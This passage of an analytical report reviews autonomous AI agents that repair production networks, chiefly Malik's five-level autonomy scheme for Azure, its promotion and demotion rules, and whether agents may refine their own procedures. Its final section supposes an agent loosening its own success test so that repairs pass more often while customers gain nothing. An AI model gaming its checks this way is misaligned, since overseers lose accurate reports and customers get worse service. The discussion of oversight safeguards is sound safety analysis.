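The gap probably exists partly for practical reasons. Researchers can test a diagnosis against old records, but to test a repair they need a network that someone is willing to risk breaking. Companies that run acting agents also have little incentive to publish failures. The gap therefore doesn't show that these agents are unsafe, but an operator that buys one will have to produce most of the missing evidence itself.

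### The Azure account

Malik, who works for Microsoft's Azure cloud business, wrote the most ambitious published account of agents repairing a production network. Malik describes the network only as a major cloud provider's. The system has five levels of autonomy, separate from TM Forum's.

| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out |
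| 1 | Supervised | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the work afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Act without people on approved categories of incident |
| 4 | Self-improving | Refine its own operating procedures in light of the results |

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90 per cent of incidents without human help where the type of failure is well understood. Repairs that used to take hours now take minutes. The system acted unnecessarily in less than 5 per cent of cases, and none of those mistakes had an effect visible to customers.

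These results are impressive if they hold up, but the paper has a single author, from the company, and gives no counts. A record of no harm to customers would be consistent with a true rate of harm of up to nearly 5 per cent if there were 60 unnecessary repairs, or up to 0.05 per cent if there were 6,000. The paper also omits how many incidents fell outside the well-understood categories, so the 90 per cent could be most of the network's faults or a small part of them.

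Malik's 5 per cent figure for unnecessary repairs is hard to compare with other tests because it seems to be a share of all cases. Tseng and colleagues, for example, counted mistakes on healthy networks only. If one alarm in ten were false and the agent acted on half of those, it would make unnecessary repairs in 5 per cent of all cases but in half of the cases where the network was healthy.

The improvement in repair time may also be partly due to which faults the agent handles. Suppose people used to fix 80 easy faults in 30 minutes each and 20 hard ones in 180 minutes each, an average of 60 minutes. An agent now fixes the easy ones in 5 minutes each and leaves the hard ones to people. Comparing the agent's 5 minutes with the old 60-minute average suggests a twelvefold improvement, but the improvement on the easy faults is sixfold, and the average over all 100 faults has fallen only to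 40 minutes. Malik compares the agent's incidents with a "human-driven baseline" without saying whether the two sets were equally hard.

### Raising and lowering authority

In Malik's system, an agent moves up a level when it has met thresholds on five measures for a minimum period. The measures are its success rate, its time to repair, its share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, how often software rolls its changes back, and how often people override it. Requiring all five is sound, because an agent can't make up for frequent rollbacks by being fast. Malik doesn't specify the thresholds or the minimum period.

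The override rate is the weakest of the five measures because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop paying attention. Before relying on it, the operator should plant bad proposals to check that reviewers still catch mistakes.

An agent needs a longer record for actions that could do more harm. By the earlier comparison, a modest record is enough for a cost change, which does little harm and can be reversed, while the card restart needs about 150 clean attempts. For the most damaging actions, the agent should keep asking however good its record. Promotion should therefore apply to one action on one class of equipment. Malik promotes and demotes agents partly by category of incident, which is broader, since an agent could respond to "link errors" with either a cost change or a card restart.

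Malik's system demotes the agent automatically. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Patterns of human overrides trigger a review.

A stricter threshold catches a failing agent sooner but also demotes sound agents more often. Suppose an agent normally fails in 2 per cent of attempts and the software demotes it after three failures in 50. The software would demote a sound agent by chance in about 8 per cent of 50-attempt periods. If the true failure rate rose to 10 per cent, the rule would catch it within 50 attempts about 89 per cent of the time. That is reasonable for cost changes. For an action that could cut off a site, the operator should demote the agent after one failure and investigate.

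A demotion can also come when reviewers are busiest, because failures cluster in large outages. The operator can reduce this problem by letting the agent keep its few pre-approved holding actions, and should never let a demotion block a rollback.

The operator should also stop counting an agent's earlier record when the agent's model changes. Smith and Pai require the operator to review its rules after any significant change, including a change of AI model. Smaller changes can matter as much. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best agent's pass rate fell from 85.2 to 73.8 per cent when they switched on extended reasoning in the same model, partly because the agent sometimes gave up after an error message. The operator can use the faults it has already collected to rerun replay and simulation on the changed agent within days, and then repeat the shadow stage before restoring write access.

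### Should an agent refine its own procedures?

Malik's top level appears to conflict with Smith and Pai's ban on self-modification. Under their draft, an agent must not change its own configuration, rules, action registry, block lists or safety settings, or accept such changes from the AI model. It also may not suggest or draft amendments to the rules, because people must write and approve every amendment.

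The conflict depends on what counts as a procedure. If an agent learns to read the light level before the error counters because that finds faults sooner, it has changed only the order of its queries, and the gate still tests whatever it proposes. That kind of learning seems fairly safe, as long as the queries stay within the bounds.

But each playbook in Malik's system includes preconditions and criteria for verifying that the repair worked, as well as a list of steps. An agent that could rewrite those criteria could relax its own test of success. For example, it might learn that repairs pass more often if the packet-loss limit is 0.4 per cent instead of 0.1. Its success rate would rise and its rollbacks would fall, which are two of the measures that earn promotion, but customers' service would be no better. This could happen without any intention to cheat if the learning process keeps whatever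 changes improve the score.

Malik describes validating playbooks against historical data before use, but leaves open whether a person approves the agent's refinements at Level 4. Replaying old incidents would catch a playbook that no longer fixes known faults. It might not reveal that the test for a successful repair had been loosened, because most of the old repairs would pass the looser test too.

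Smith and Pai's ban on suggestions goes further than safety requires. An agent that is repeatedly blocked by a badly written rule may be the first to have evidence of the problem, and a written suggestion changes nothing until somebody acts on it. But a busy engineer might approve a persuasive draft without thinking it through. An operator can get most of the benefit by using ordinary software to list the rules that blocked proposals engineers later judged sound, and leaving any rewriting to people.

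One workable division lets the agent revise how it investigates but keeps the registry, bounds, success tests and promotion thresholds where its account can't write to them. Smith and Pai recommend that the software compare the governance document with a stored fingerprint at startup and log a warning if the document has changed. An operator could extend that check to the success tests and thresholds and, if any have changed, keep repairs switched off until a person confirms the change.
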